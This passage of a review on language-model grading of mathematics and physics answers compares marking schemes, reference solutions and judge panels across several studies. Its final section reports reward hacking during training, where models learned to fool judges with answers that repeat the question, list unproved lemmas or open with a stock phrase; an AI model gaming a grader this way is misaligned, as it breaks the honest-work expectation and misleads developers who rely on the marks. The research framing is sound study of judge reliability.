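0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74,

or 74%. If the list also draws attention away from everything else, so that the judge finds only 35% of unlisted errors, the total falls to 0.54 + 0.14 = 68%.

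Whether 68% is good depends on how the judge would do without the list. Let c be the share of errors that the list covers. With the list, the judge finds a share L of the listed errors and U of the others. Without it, the judge finds L₀ and U₀ of the same two groups. The list increases overall detection if

c(L − L₀) > (1 − c)(U₀ − U),

so the break-even coverage is

c* = (U₀ − U) / [(L − L₀) + (U₀ − U)].

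If the judge would find half of the errors in each group without help, c* = 0.15 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 27%. A list that covers 60% of errors is well worth having. Even if the judge stopped finding unlisted errors altogether, it would find 54% of all errors with the list, compared with 50% without it.

But the errors that teachers list are often ones a judge can find without the list. Any current model can detect that −2 doesn't solve √(x+6) = x. If the judge would find 80% of the listed errors anyway, c* = 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 60%, and the list in the example has no net benefit. A short list of errors that the judge tends to miss could therefore be more useful than a long list of common ones. Researchers could measure all five quantities by labelling each error as listed or unlisted and having the judge mark the same answers with and without the list.

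The formula counts the errors found but not the marks deducted for them, so it leaves out what may be the list's main benefit for a strong judge. An entry with a cap can correct the mark even when the judge would have found the same errors without the list.

### False matches with correct work

The calculation also leaves out correct answers. If the judge already marks these correctly, a list can only make its verdicts on them worse. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the list raises the share of them that the judge detects from 50% to 68%. The judge then finds 7.2 more wrong answers. If the list also makes the judge fault an extra 5% of the 60 correct answers, 3 students lose marks they deserved, and the net gain is 4.2 correct verdicts.

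If a share w of the answers is wrong and detection rises by D, the extra false rejections cancel the benefit when they reach wD / (1 − w) of the correct answers. This limit is 12% in this class and 2% in a stronger class with only 10 wrong answers, so the same list could improve grading in one class and worsen it in the other. If failing a correct answer is three times as bad as missing an error, the limits fall to 4% and about 0.7%.

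As with a reference solution, the harm may fall mainly on students who use unusual methods. All 3 might have solved the equation Cleo's way.

Longer lists make false matches more likely. If each entry has an independent 0.5% chance of matching a correct answer by mistake, the chance of at least one false match is 2.5% with 5 entries and 9.5% with 20. Suppose the 5 most common errors make up 45% of all errors, and the next 15 bring the total to 60%. At the detection rates above (90% for listed errors, 35% for unlisted ones and 50% without a list), a judge with the short list catches 3.9 more wrong answers than with no list but marks 1.5 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.4. With the long list, it catches 7.2 more but marks 5.7 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 1.5. The comparison probably favours the long list, since it assumes that 20 entries distract the judge no more than 5 do.

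## Evidence from real examinations and courses

Most of the answers in the earlier experiments were written by models or were good solutions that researchers had deliberately damaged. Even *RealMath-Eval*, which used students' work, left out scripts with uncertain transcriptions. A model grading a real examination has to handle crossed-out lines and badly drawn graphs, and its marks could decide who passes a course or joins a national team.

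Field studies show whether a whole grading process works in real examinations and courses. They are less good at showing why it works or fails, because researchers often change the prompt, the marking scheme and how the judge reads the pages all at once.

### The Indian Physics Olympiad papers

In the largest study, from August 2026, Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions, which came to 10,364 scanned pages. Of the 416 people who wrote them, 350 sat a national theory paper, 26 sat five papers each at the final selection camp, and 40 sat a university examination in quantum mechanics.

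The judge had the questions, the solutions and the official marking schemes, which covered partial credit, common errors, alternative routes and errors carried forward. The researchers first erased the examiners' marks from the scans. They then compared the judge's marks with the final official marks, which a second examiner had checked and students could question.

The judge marked everything twice, with revised instructions the second time. Its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. In the first round, it was too generous on average in every comparison. In the second round, the average gap in total scores fell from 7.1% to 4.8% of the maximum on the national paper, and from 9.4% to 3.8% on the university one.

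Both rounds selected the same five-student team as the examiners did. On the national paper, both also found 31 of the official top 40, but the first found only 3 of the top 10 and the second found 7. In the university course, the number of students who would have received their official grade rose from 26 to 34 out of 40.

Agreement was weaker on single question parts:

| Papers | Parts compared | Exact match: round 1 | Exact match: round 2 | Off by more than 1 point: round 1 | Off by more than 1 point: round 2 |
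|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National theory | 4,200 | 61% | 71% | 15% | 8% |
| Camp, theory | 1,482 | 70% | 75% | 8% | 6% |
| Camp, experiment | 416 | 45% | 56% | 25% | 14% |
| Quantum mechanics | 960 | 63% | 69% | 8% | 4% |
| All | 7,058 | 63% | 70% | 13% | 7% |

The judge had most of its difficulty with partial credit. In the second round, it gave partial credit to 86% of the parts that the examiners had given partial credit, but it matched the exact mark on only 32.8% of them, up from 24.6%. It also gave some credit to a fifth of the parts that the examiners had marked zero. Of these, the answers that the researchers reviewed often contained plausible symbols, tables or diagrams.

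Pathak and colleagues say the detailed schemes were central to the strong agreement. That is plausible, but the judge had the schemes in both rounds, so the study can't show how much they contributed or whether the entries on common errors mattered.

### Three rewritten marking schemes

Between the rounds, the researchers looked for questions on which the judge and the examiners disagreed often or by a lot, and rewrote the schemes for three of them.

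The question reported in most detail is from the quantum mechanics exam and concerns Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that textbooks picture as a rotation in a plane. The original marking scheme gave 1 point for a correct diagram with all symbols explained and 2 points for a detailed mathematical description. Markers had to work out a suitable allocation for incomplete answers. One student drew a circuit and described the method in words. The judge gave this answer 2 out of 3, while the official mark was 0.5.

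The new scheme split the 3 points into five items:

- 0.5 for labelling the two axes with the correct states
- 0.5 for showing a rotation by 2θ
- 0.5 for defining the state perpendicular to the target
- 0.5 for the action of the first operator, O
- 1 for the action of the full operator, G

With this version, the judge recognised that a circuit sketch was not the required diagram and gave 0.5. Across all 40 students, its average error on the question fell from 1.1 to 0.4 marks, and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%.

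The second rewrite was for a graph of temperature against entropy in a heat cycle. The old scheme gave 0.5 points for the correct shape without describing the curvature. The judge often gave those points to graphs that curved the wrong way, even though its reference solution included the correct graph. The new scheme described each branch, and the judge stopped crediting the wrong graphs the researchers had identified. A reference solution can therefore contain the right answer without showing which of its features earn the mark.

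The third was an 8-point thermodynamics question that asked for a reason for each option. The new marking scheme required a specific physical criterion for each one. The average error fell from 38% to 17% of the available marks, but this figure covers only 72 answers, which the researchers chose because the first marks had been far from the official ones. Some of those marks were probably far off by chance, so grading the answers again under the old scheme might also have reduced the error.

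These rewrites can't explain the whole improvement in the second round. They cover about 3.6% of the available marks and about 416 of the 7,058 comparisons. Exact matches rose from 63% to 70%, a gain of roughly 500, which is more than the rewrites could have added even if they had corrected all 416 marks. In the second round, the judge also went through long scripts page by page, noted where it found the evidence for each mark, and checked that its marks used the permitted steps. Agreement improved on every type of question, including plain numerical ones.

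The researchers also wrote the new instructions after studying disagreements on the same scripts. They recommend repeating the test on an examination they did not use when revising the instructions.

### Fine and coarse marking in a thermodynamics examination

An older study shows how much the size of the scheme's items mattered for an early judge. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, used scripts from 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich. Software turned the handwriting into text, and GPT-4 marked the result ten times. For a 15-point problem with five parts, the researchers compared three methods:

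| Shown to the judge | Marks requested | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | One for each of 22 items | 0.58 |
| Reference solution | One for each of 5 parts | 0.56 |
| Reference solution | One for the whole problem | 0.43 |

R² is the square of the linear correlation, so a value of 1 would mean that the judge's marks, plotted against the assistants' marks, fell exactly on a straight line.

The 22 items produced slightly better agreement than the five parts, but the judge often skipped items or awarded more points than an item was worth, and the program had to run it again. Kortemeyer and colleagues abandoned the method because of the cost and marked the rest of the examination by parts. When asked for a single mark, the judge still worked through the parts but added them up wrongly, in one case reporting 11.5 for marks that sum to 11.

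The judges in this comparison differed in the document they were given as well as in the number of marks. The judge with 22 items had no separate reference solution, and the other two had no detailed scheme. The judge that graded by parts was also instructed to reserve high marks for "almost perfect agreement with the sample solution". A student who used an unexpected method, like Cleo, could have lost marks because of this instruction, but the study doesn't report on such students.

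Grading by parts reached an R² of only 0.46 on the full examination. Of the students the judge passed, 95% had really passed, but it failed about half of those who should have passed. Handwriting caused much of the trouble. The transcription software sometimes included work that the student had crossed out, and it missed many graphs. When the software couldn't read a script at all, the judge gave very low marks in all ten runs, and those marks looked reliable because they hardly varied.

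### Deciding which marks to trust

In a follow-up study, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) used the same scripts with better handwriting recognition and a newer judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the judge only the scheme items for one part at a time, so that it had fewer to handle at once.

They then tried to improve the items without looking at the human marks. Over two rounds, they rewrote items on which the judge's ten marks varied widely or followed an odd pattern across students. Agreement with the assistants became slightly worse. The statistics also did not reveal copying mistakes in two items.

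The olympiad researchers had more success with their rewrites, probably because they started from disagreements with examiners. Erratic marks suggest that an item is unclear, but they don't show what the examiner wanted.

The second part of the follow-up worked better. Kortemeyer and Nöhl used item response theory, a statistical model of tests, to predict how each student would do on each item. The predicted chance of success is

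p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. If the judge's mark is far from the prediction, a person marks the item instead. For example, if θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, the prediction is 0.88. If the judge gives 20% credit, the gap is 0.68, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 used in the main example.

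With this limit alone, the program accepted 80% of the judge's marks, and R² was 0.72. When it also sent a person every item that received no credit, it accepted half the marks and R² rose to 0.91. With stricter settings, it accepted about a fifth of the marks and R² was 0.96.

These figures make the judge look better than it was. The researchers added up only the accepted items for each student. A student with 30 accepted items would tend to have a higher total from both the judge and the assistants than a student with 5, which alone creates a correlation. The rule is still useful, because a wrongly failed student is more likely to get a second look.

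In the olympiad study, the judge rated its own confidence. At the selection camp, 1,724 of 1,898 marks had high confidence and no request for review, but 87 of these were still off by more than a point. The rounded percentages in the table imply about 147 such errors in all. Human reviewers who checked only the other 174 marks (9% of the total) would have found about 60 of these errors, or about 40%.

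### Whether newer models changed the picture

The olympiad correlations correspond to R² values between 0.83 and 0.94, compared with 0.46 for the thermodynamics examination two years earlier. Newer models read handwriting much better and can follow long lists of items, which probably explains much of the difference. But the examinations and grading schemes also differ, and none of these studies repeats the comparison between 22 items and five parts on a current model.

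*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* offers a closer comparison over time, although most of its answers came from ChatGPT-4o rather than students. Six language models from 2024 and early 2025 graded these answers using the mark scheme. A line fitted to o1's marks implies that it would give 88% to an answer worth nothing and 99% to a perfect one. For o3-mini, the most accurate of the six, the figures are 31% and 100%. The models did much worse without the mark scheme, so the researchers dropped that condition.

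Judges from late 2025 over-marked far less but still had trouble with partial credit. Part of the improvement may come from having the newer judges mark each answer separately. The older judges were given three answers at once, and the quality of the first may have influenced the marks for the others.

More detailed marking schemes can also help when the model can keep track of them. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, found that GPT-4o marked undergraduate physics more consistently with a detailed checklist than with a scheme for overall quality. The wording of the prompt mattered less. GPT-4o agreed least with human markers on middling answers.

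The checklist also helped human graders agree. Pathak and colleagues report that when four instructors in that study marked 20 answers, their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.88 with the overall scheme to 0.94 with the checklist. On middling answers it rose from 0.28 to 0.89, but these were only some of the 20, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

It is less clear whether the number of items itself matters, because splitting the Grover question into five items also made each requirement explicit. For the temperature graph, the main change was to spell out what "correct shape" meant, which was enough to stop the judge from crediting the wrong graphs. In RAND's tests, separate criteria did worse than simpler approaches, which is another reason not to split a scheme without adding information.

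### Proofs in a university course

A marking scheme can also describe levels of quality instead of steps, which leaves the marker to decide, for example, whether a flaw is minor. The course studied in *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this kind of scheme. The paper's sample scheme gives 8 points for a fully correct solution, 6.5 for one with all the main ideas but minor flaws, and 5 for "significant and concrete partial progress".

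They took 30 students' answers to the hardest question on an assignment in a course on economics and computing. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a judge graded each one independently. The judge combined three copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, two to grade the answer and one to choose between the results, and it had the scheme and the instructor's solution. The table shows how often each pair chose the same level for the quality of the solution:

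| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and judge | Undergraduate and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

The later parts depended on the earlier ones, so a marker had to decide how far an early mistake should count against later work. On part E, the two graduate assistants nearly always made the same decision, and the judge usually made a different one. Agreement on writing quality was higher, but it also fell on part E, to 63% between the assistants and the judge.

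When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The judge often found the same errors as the assistants but chose a lower level. It also marked down answers that skipped steps, even where the course allowed students to skip them.

The grading prompt stated twice that an answer did not have to match the sample solution, but some students still lost marks for taking a different approach. A general instruction to allow other methods was therefore not enough to stop this grader from penalizing them. Mahinpei and colleagues don't report how many students this affected or how many of their solutions were fully valid.

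An earlier pilot compared prompts with and without the instructor's solution. Agreement about solution quality was 40% with it and 35% without it on long answers, and 55% and 48% on short answers. The 95% intervals are 37 to 40 percentage points wide, so these gains could easily be chance. Adding a single graded example reduced agreement from 35% to 13% on long answers, and from 48% to 5% on long answers without mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the essay experiments that a poorly chosen example can mislead a judge, although it comes from only two long problems and an old model.

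### Strict and liberal partial credit

The judges in a mathematics examination from July 2026 also seemed too strict at first. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six judges mark 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. The original prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. After seeing the early results, Sapkota and Murshed added a liberal prompt that gave credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation, but did not let the judge assume reasoning that wasn't there.

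The table shows mean absolute error in marks and the linear correlation of total scores for five of the judges:

| Judge | Error per question: strict | Error per question: liberal | Error in total: strict | Error in total: liberal | Correlation of totals: strict | Correlation of totals: liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
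| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The sixth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had lower errors with the liberal prompt. The table omits it because its reported error on the total score with the strict prompt is larger than its errors on the seven questions combined, which is impossible if the total is the sum of the question scores.

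The liberal prompt reduced every judge's error. However, it barely changed how well most of them ranked the students, and it made Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking worse. Much of the benefit probably came from raising marks that had been too low. Sapkota and Murshed designed the prompt after seeing marks on this examination, so another class might need a different adjustment.

Even the best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, was probably about as inaccurate as giving every student the class average. Judging from the reported figures, the students' official totals covered a range of about 30 points. With an ordinary spread of marks, giving everyone the average would probably be off by 6 to 8 points. The judges matched the human mark exactly on at most 22% of answers. Practical problems may have contributed to these poor results, because Gemini sometimes failed to find the file of scripts, and the researchers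 had to split the scripts into three batches for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why totals usually agree better than parts

One student in the thermodynamics study received 11.5 out of 15 from the assistants and an average of 11.535 from the judge. The totals are close because disagreements on individual items, which add up to 5.3 points, nearly cancel out. The judge gave 2.7 points too many on five items that deserved none, and about 2.65 too few across sixteen others.

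Totals also correlate better than parts because good students tend to do well throughout an examination. Suppose that there are ten parts, and that general ability and luck with the particular part contribute equally to the variance in students' marks on each one. If the judge's errors have the same variance as each of these contributions, the correlation on a single part is √(2/3), or about 0.82. Over ten parts, the differences in ability add up while many of the errors cancel, so the correlation of the totals rises to √(110/120), or about 0.96.

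This works only if the errors on different parts are independent. If half of the error variance comes from something that affects a student's whole script, such as handwriting the judge can't read, the correlation is still 0.82 on a single part, but it is also 0.82 for the totals, and adding questions would not raise it.

When a judge is too harsh on everyone, its errors add up from question to question. In the mathematics examination, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking with the strict prompt was off by 2.29 marks per question, or 16.0 over seven questions. Its error on the total was 15.96, so almost none of the error cancelled. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the liberal prompt had errors that summed to 13.2 marks over the seven questions, but some of them cancelled, and its error on the total was only 8.0.

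The weak correlations in that examination may also have a simpler cause. It had only seven questions and 28 students from one course, while the national physics paper had 350 candidates. Students from one course may differ less in ability, which would make them harder to rank.

### Why some judges over-mark and others under-mark

The judges in the physics studies were mostly too generous, while those in the proof course and the mathematics examination were too strict. The subject is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, since the judge in *RealMath-Eval* gave high-school mathematics students too much credit for work that followed an error.

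The instructions explain part of the difference. Changing their wording from strict to liberal improved total scores in the mathematics examination by several points, with the same model and questions.

The form of the scheme may also affect the grades. Adding up points encourages the judge to look for things to credit, and a vague item such as "correct shape" is easy to satisfy. If the scheme instead uses levels of quality, with the top level reserved for work without significant flaws, a judge that notices every omission will keep choosing a lower level. Human graders also apply different standards. The assistants in the proof course forgave steps their students had learned to skip, while the olympiad examiners gave zero to some work that looked relevant.

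As with the solar cell answers, the same judge can be too generous or too harsh overall depending on how much of the work is good, because any error on an answer that deserves zero raises the mark and any error on one that deserves full marks lowers it. In the second olympiad round, the judge raised 20% of the zeros, typically by about one mark, and lowered 13% of the full marks. Suppose each of these errors is exactly one mark and the errors on partial credit cancel out. In a hard examination with 60 zeros and 20 full marks among 100 parts, the judge would add 12 marks and remove 2.6, a net gain of 9.4. In an easy one with 20 zeros and 60 full marks, it would add 4 and remove 7.8, a net loss of 3.8.

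Adjusting a language model's marks by its average error on an earlier exam could therefore make the marks on the next exam less accurate. It is safer to check a sample of the new scripts, looking separately at answers that deserve no credit, partial credit and full marks.

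## How working evaluation systems write and apply marking schemes

Teams that rank or train language models for mathematics need marks for thousands of proofs, far more than experts can read. Their reports explain in detail how they write marking schemes, choose judges and settle disagreements. But these teams usually change several parts of a procedure at once, so their reports are better evidence that a procedure worked than of why it worked.

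### MathArena's procedure for the 2026 US olympiad

For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model released before that contest scored just under 5%. A year later, the MathArena team gave language models most of the grading work. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each problem with several reference solutions and drafted a marking scheme, following the method of Ma and colleagues.
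2. The team revised most of the drafts heavily by hand.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof in a common style without changing the mathematics, and the team checked that it had done so.
4. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the rewritten proof against the scheme. They could run code to check calculations.
5. If the three marks were within one point of each other, the lowest became the grade. Otherwise, each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks became the grade.
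6. People reviewed every solution with the judges' explanations beside it.

Because of a bug, the program used a two-point limit in step 5, so marks of 5, 6 and 7 produced a 5 without further review. The team recommends a one-point limit for future use.

Several draft schemes were too poor to use. Some were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches. Even after the revisions, small faults in wording misled the judges, and the team concluded that it had underestimated how much the schemes matter. The paper doesn't count these faults or quote the misleading phrases. A hypothetical example is a scheme for √(x+6) = x that gives a mark for "substituting the false root into the original equation". A judge that read this literally would withhold the mark from Dan, who rejected his false root because x cannot be negative. He would get the mark if the scheme instead said "gives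 a valid reason for rejecting the false root".

### Three judges compared with one

The table shows the total scores of three models, first after human review and then as the judges gave them.

| Marks from | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Three judges together | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
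| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

The percentages fit totals out of 168 points, which would be four attempts at six 7-point problems. If so, the three judges together scored two of the models one point too low and the third exactly right. GPT-5.4 alone scored one model one point too high and the other two exactly right, so the panel did no better than its best member. A team that doesn't know in advance which judge is best may still want a panel, since Gemini alone gave Claude's proofs 32 points too many, or about 1.3 per solution.

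Both judges gave flawed proofs higher scores than the human reviewers did, but there is little sign that they favoured their own work. Gemini gave back about 44% of the points that the reviewers had deducted from its own proofs and 36% of those deducted from Claude's. Claude gave back about 22% of the points deducted from its own proofs and 23% of those deducted from Gemini's.

Taking the lowest mark suits judges with this fault, but it would do harm with judges that sometimes mark down good work. If each of three judges had an independent 10% chance of wrongly taking a point off a perfect proof, 27% of perfect proofs would lose a point.

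The close match with the human grades is also weaker evidence of the judges' accuracy because the reviewers had read the judges' explanations. Two of the six problems were in geometry, and many models answered them with pages of algebra. When reviewing those answers, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every error, and mainly checked that similar errors received similar deductions. The human grades would therefore also have missed any error that all three judges missed.

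### Tasks that are easier to mark

MathArena has since retired its olympiad tests, partly because models had become too good at them. Its current tests don't require a judge to mark an ordinary proof. In one, the judge only compares a final answer with the key, and it agreed with the established label on 99.65% of earlier responses. In another, the model being tested must write a formal proof that a computer can check.

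A third test, BrokenArXiv, asks models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge has to classify only what the model did:

- 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement
- 1 point for quietly changing the statement and proving the new version
- 2 points for admitting the change, or admitting that the proof is incomplete
- 3 points for pointing out that the statement is false

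On 100 sampled responses, the judge agreed with a human 95 times, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. Three other judges gave the same verdict at least 96.9% of the time, although one model's score varied by up to 7.5 percentage points between judges because some of its answers were ambiguous. The scheme measures whether a model is honest about failing but can't measure how good a proof is. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%.

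### Choosing a scheme to fit the approach

MathArena wrote one scheme per problem and tried to make it cover several routes. *RefGrader*, published in October 2025, instead fits the scheme to the route that the answer takes. Its researchers collected many correct solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked in five steps:

1. It grouped the reference solutions by similarity.
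2. It matched the answer to the closest group.
3. It broke the reference solution into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divided 7 points among the main ideas and set rules for partial credit.
5. It looked for errors in the answer and for contradictions with the reference, then applied the scheme.

Only the matching and the final grading have to run again for each new answer. The program can store the results of the other steps.

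The researchers tried several ways to divide the points. One gave more points to ideas that are hard to think of. Another gave points for milestones, which an answer reached by proving an intermediate statement from the reference solution or an equivalent one. They tested each version on two sets of model-written proofs with human grades. One set came from MathArena, and the other had 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad picks its questions.

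| Method | Mean absolute error: MathArena | Weighted kappa: MathArena | Mean absolute error: Shortlist | Weighted kappa: Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matched reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Plain scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Points by difficulty of idea | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Points by milestone | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
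| Difficulty and milestones combined | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Single-step grading was less accurate than giving every proof the average grade, which would have produced errors of 1.87 and 1.68. It hardly ever gave a mark below 3, even to proofs that deserved 0.

The reference seems to have mostly helped the judge tell better proofs from worse ones, and the scheme seems to have mostly helped it choose the right level. On the Shortlist proofs, the matched reference raised the linear correlation with human grades from 0.60 to 0.70, and the plain scheme added only 0.03 more. But the scheme lowered the average error by 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the reference.

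These results also suggest that the schemes in ProofBench, which the experts and the judges shared, probably helped not only by giving the judges the examiner's conventions. Here the model wrote its own schemes, and the human graders did not use them. MathArena's graders had worked independently, and the Shortlist graders used a general four-level scale. The schemes still removed a large part of the error.

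The evidence for matching by approach is much weaker. Every version with a reference also had the matching step, so no comparison shows whether a matched reference works better than an arbitrary one. That comparison would matter most to a student like Cleo. If nobody on the forum had solved the equation her way, the program would still assign her to the nearest group and look for contradictions with it.

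Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because running the single-step judge repeatedly and averaging its marks gave no consistent gain. But averaging the marks from four of the methods reduced the error on the Shortlist proofs to 1.11.

### Repeated marking and changes of judge

A year later, *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* reused this procedure to compare small models trained on different data. Its researchers first checked several judges against 90 human-graded proofs:

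| Judge | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron (30 billion parameters), one run | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, mean of five runs | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one run | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | 0.766 |
| Mean of the three judges | 0.803 |

Five runs brought the cheap judge close to the expensive ones. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose each of Nemotron's marks is a stable opinion of the proof plus random noise, and the noise is independent between runs. If the stable opinion correlates with the human grade at R, and v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the stable opinion, the mean of k runs correlates at

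r = R / √(1 + v/k).

The two Nemotron figures give v ≈ 1 and R ≈ 0.79. Ten runs would then reach about 0.76, and no number of runs could exceed 0.79. About half the variance in a single mark would be noise, which would explain why repetition helped this judge so much and did little for the Gemini judge in *RefGrader*. With only 90 proofs, the estimate is imprecise, and the gap between the two Gemini versions could be due to chance.

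Changing the judge can affect marks more than the effect under study. The training method raised a small model's average proof mark from 0.97 to 1.15, a gain of 0.18. The older Gemini judge's marks were 0.34 points higher than the newer one's, nearly twice that gain. A team that graded last year's model with the older judge and this year's with the newer one could have mistaken the improvement for a decline. The researchers therefore used the same judges for every model.

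They also found a fault that averaging repeated runs could not remove. Some attempts only repeated the question for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave one such attempt 7 out of 7 in all five runs and praised its "complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof", while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 0.

The 90 test proofs had included nothing like this, so the high correlation did not reveal the problem. The researchers added a rule that if Nemotron gives the highest of the three marks and the marks differ by four points or more, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark counts. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts, 25 of them by one model. On the 90 test proofs, it lowered the correlation from 0.802 to 0.770. The researchers accepted the lower correlation because those proofs included no cases of the problem the rule was meant to fix.

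### Google DeepMind's graders

Google DeepMind built its graders while preparing a Gemini model for the 2025 IMO. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports seemingly contradictory results.

ProofAutoGrader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. It marked proofs by 14 models on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Its average marks for the models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

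IMO-GradingBench tests judges on 1,000 human-graded proofs without giving them a reference solution or grading guidelines. The judge sorts each proof into one of four categories, which convert to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. The gap between 6 and 1 follows an olympiad custom of treating a problem as essentially solved or not solved. The four categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The lowest mean absolute error was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. A perfect judge would still have an error of 3.9%, because the human graders could also give marks from 2 to 5.

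Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. ProofAutoGrader had more context, and its figures compare averages over 30 problems, in which many errors cancel. The second reason could account for the high correlation almost by itself. On the basic problems, the models' human scores ranged from 12% to 89%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points per problem. Suppose the judge's mark for a single proof has a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which would make it nearly useless to a student. Averaged over 30 problems, the error shrinks to 2.5/√30, or about 0.46 points. The correlation between averages would then be

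1.6 / √(1.6² + 0.46²) ≈ 0.96,

the same as the reported figure. On the advanced problems, two Gemini models scored 66% and 38% and the others 25% or less, which also makes a high correlation easier to reach.

ProofAutoGrader is probably better than this imaginary judge, but the correlations can't show that. They do support using it to rank models that differ widely in ability. Luong and colleagues recommend that humans check individual grades, because ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed large logical errors and graded some unconventional correct solutions too harshly.

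The missing experiment is to run the same judges on IMO-GradingBench with the references and guidelines added. Grayzel's test of cheap judges came close, because it used 200 olympiad proofs from this benchmark and gave the judges reference solutions, but no judge marked the proofs without them. The cheap judges cost up to 100 times less than the frontier ones.

Human graders use references too. For the *Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs, experts could consult a reference solution while they labelled each proof correct or incorrect. A judge that disagrees with these labels without seeing the reference had less information than the expert. The reference may also have biased the experts, for example by making them suspicious of an unfamiliar approach. If so, a judge given the same reference would seem more accurate than it is, because it would share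 their bias.

### When marks become a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a judge marks them, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those with the highest marks. A judge's consistent mistakes therefore matter much more than in an examination. If a judge gives 7 out of 7 to an answer that only repeats the question, students rarely discover this, but a model that tries millions of answers may, and training will then reinforce such answers.

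Partial credit provides a subtler way to gain marks. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem earns 7 points when it succeeds, which is 10% of the time, and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Suppose also that an answer which confidently states every expected lemma but proves none of them gets 5 points from the judge 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.0. Training would favour the second strategy, although it never produces a valid proof. These numbers are invented, but judges in the planted-error tests did give high marks to proofs that merely contained the expected steps.

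Even without any deception, a developer who compares only average marks can pick the model that writes fewer nearly complete proofs. In the hint-splicing study, a model trained on all the repaired solutions averaged 1.21 points, compared with 1.15 for one trained after the researchers removed 121 faulty solutions. But only 25 of the first model's 1,440 attempts were nearly complete proofs (6 points or more), compared with 41 for the second.

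*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a failed training run in which the judge only had to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. The model being trained learned to write little more than an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge marked as correct.

A marking scheme can still be a better reward than an answer key. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), training on final answers alone produced many solutions with "miracle steps", which jump to the right answer without a valid derivation, as Ana does. Training on marks from problem-specific schemes reduced miracle steps by 71%. When the models made 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 American contest, the share of problems with at least one attempt that was right in both answer and reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

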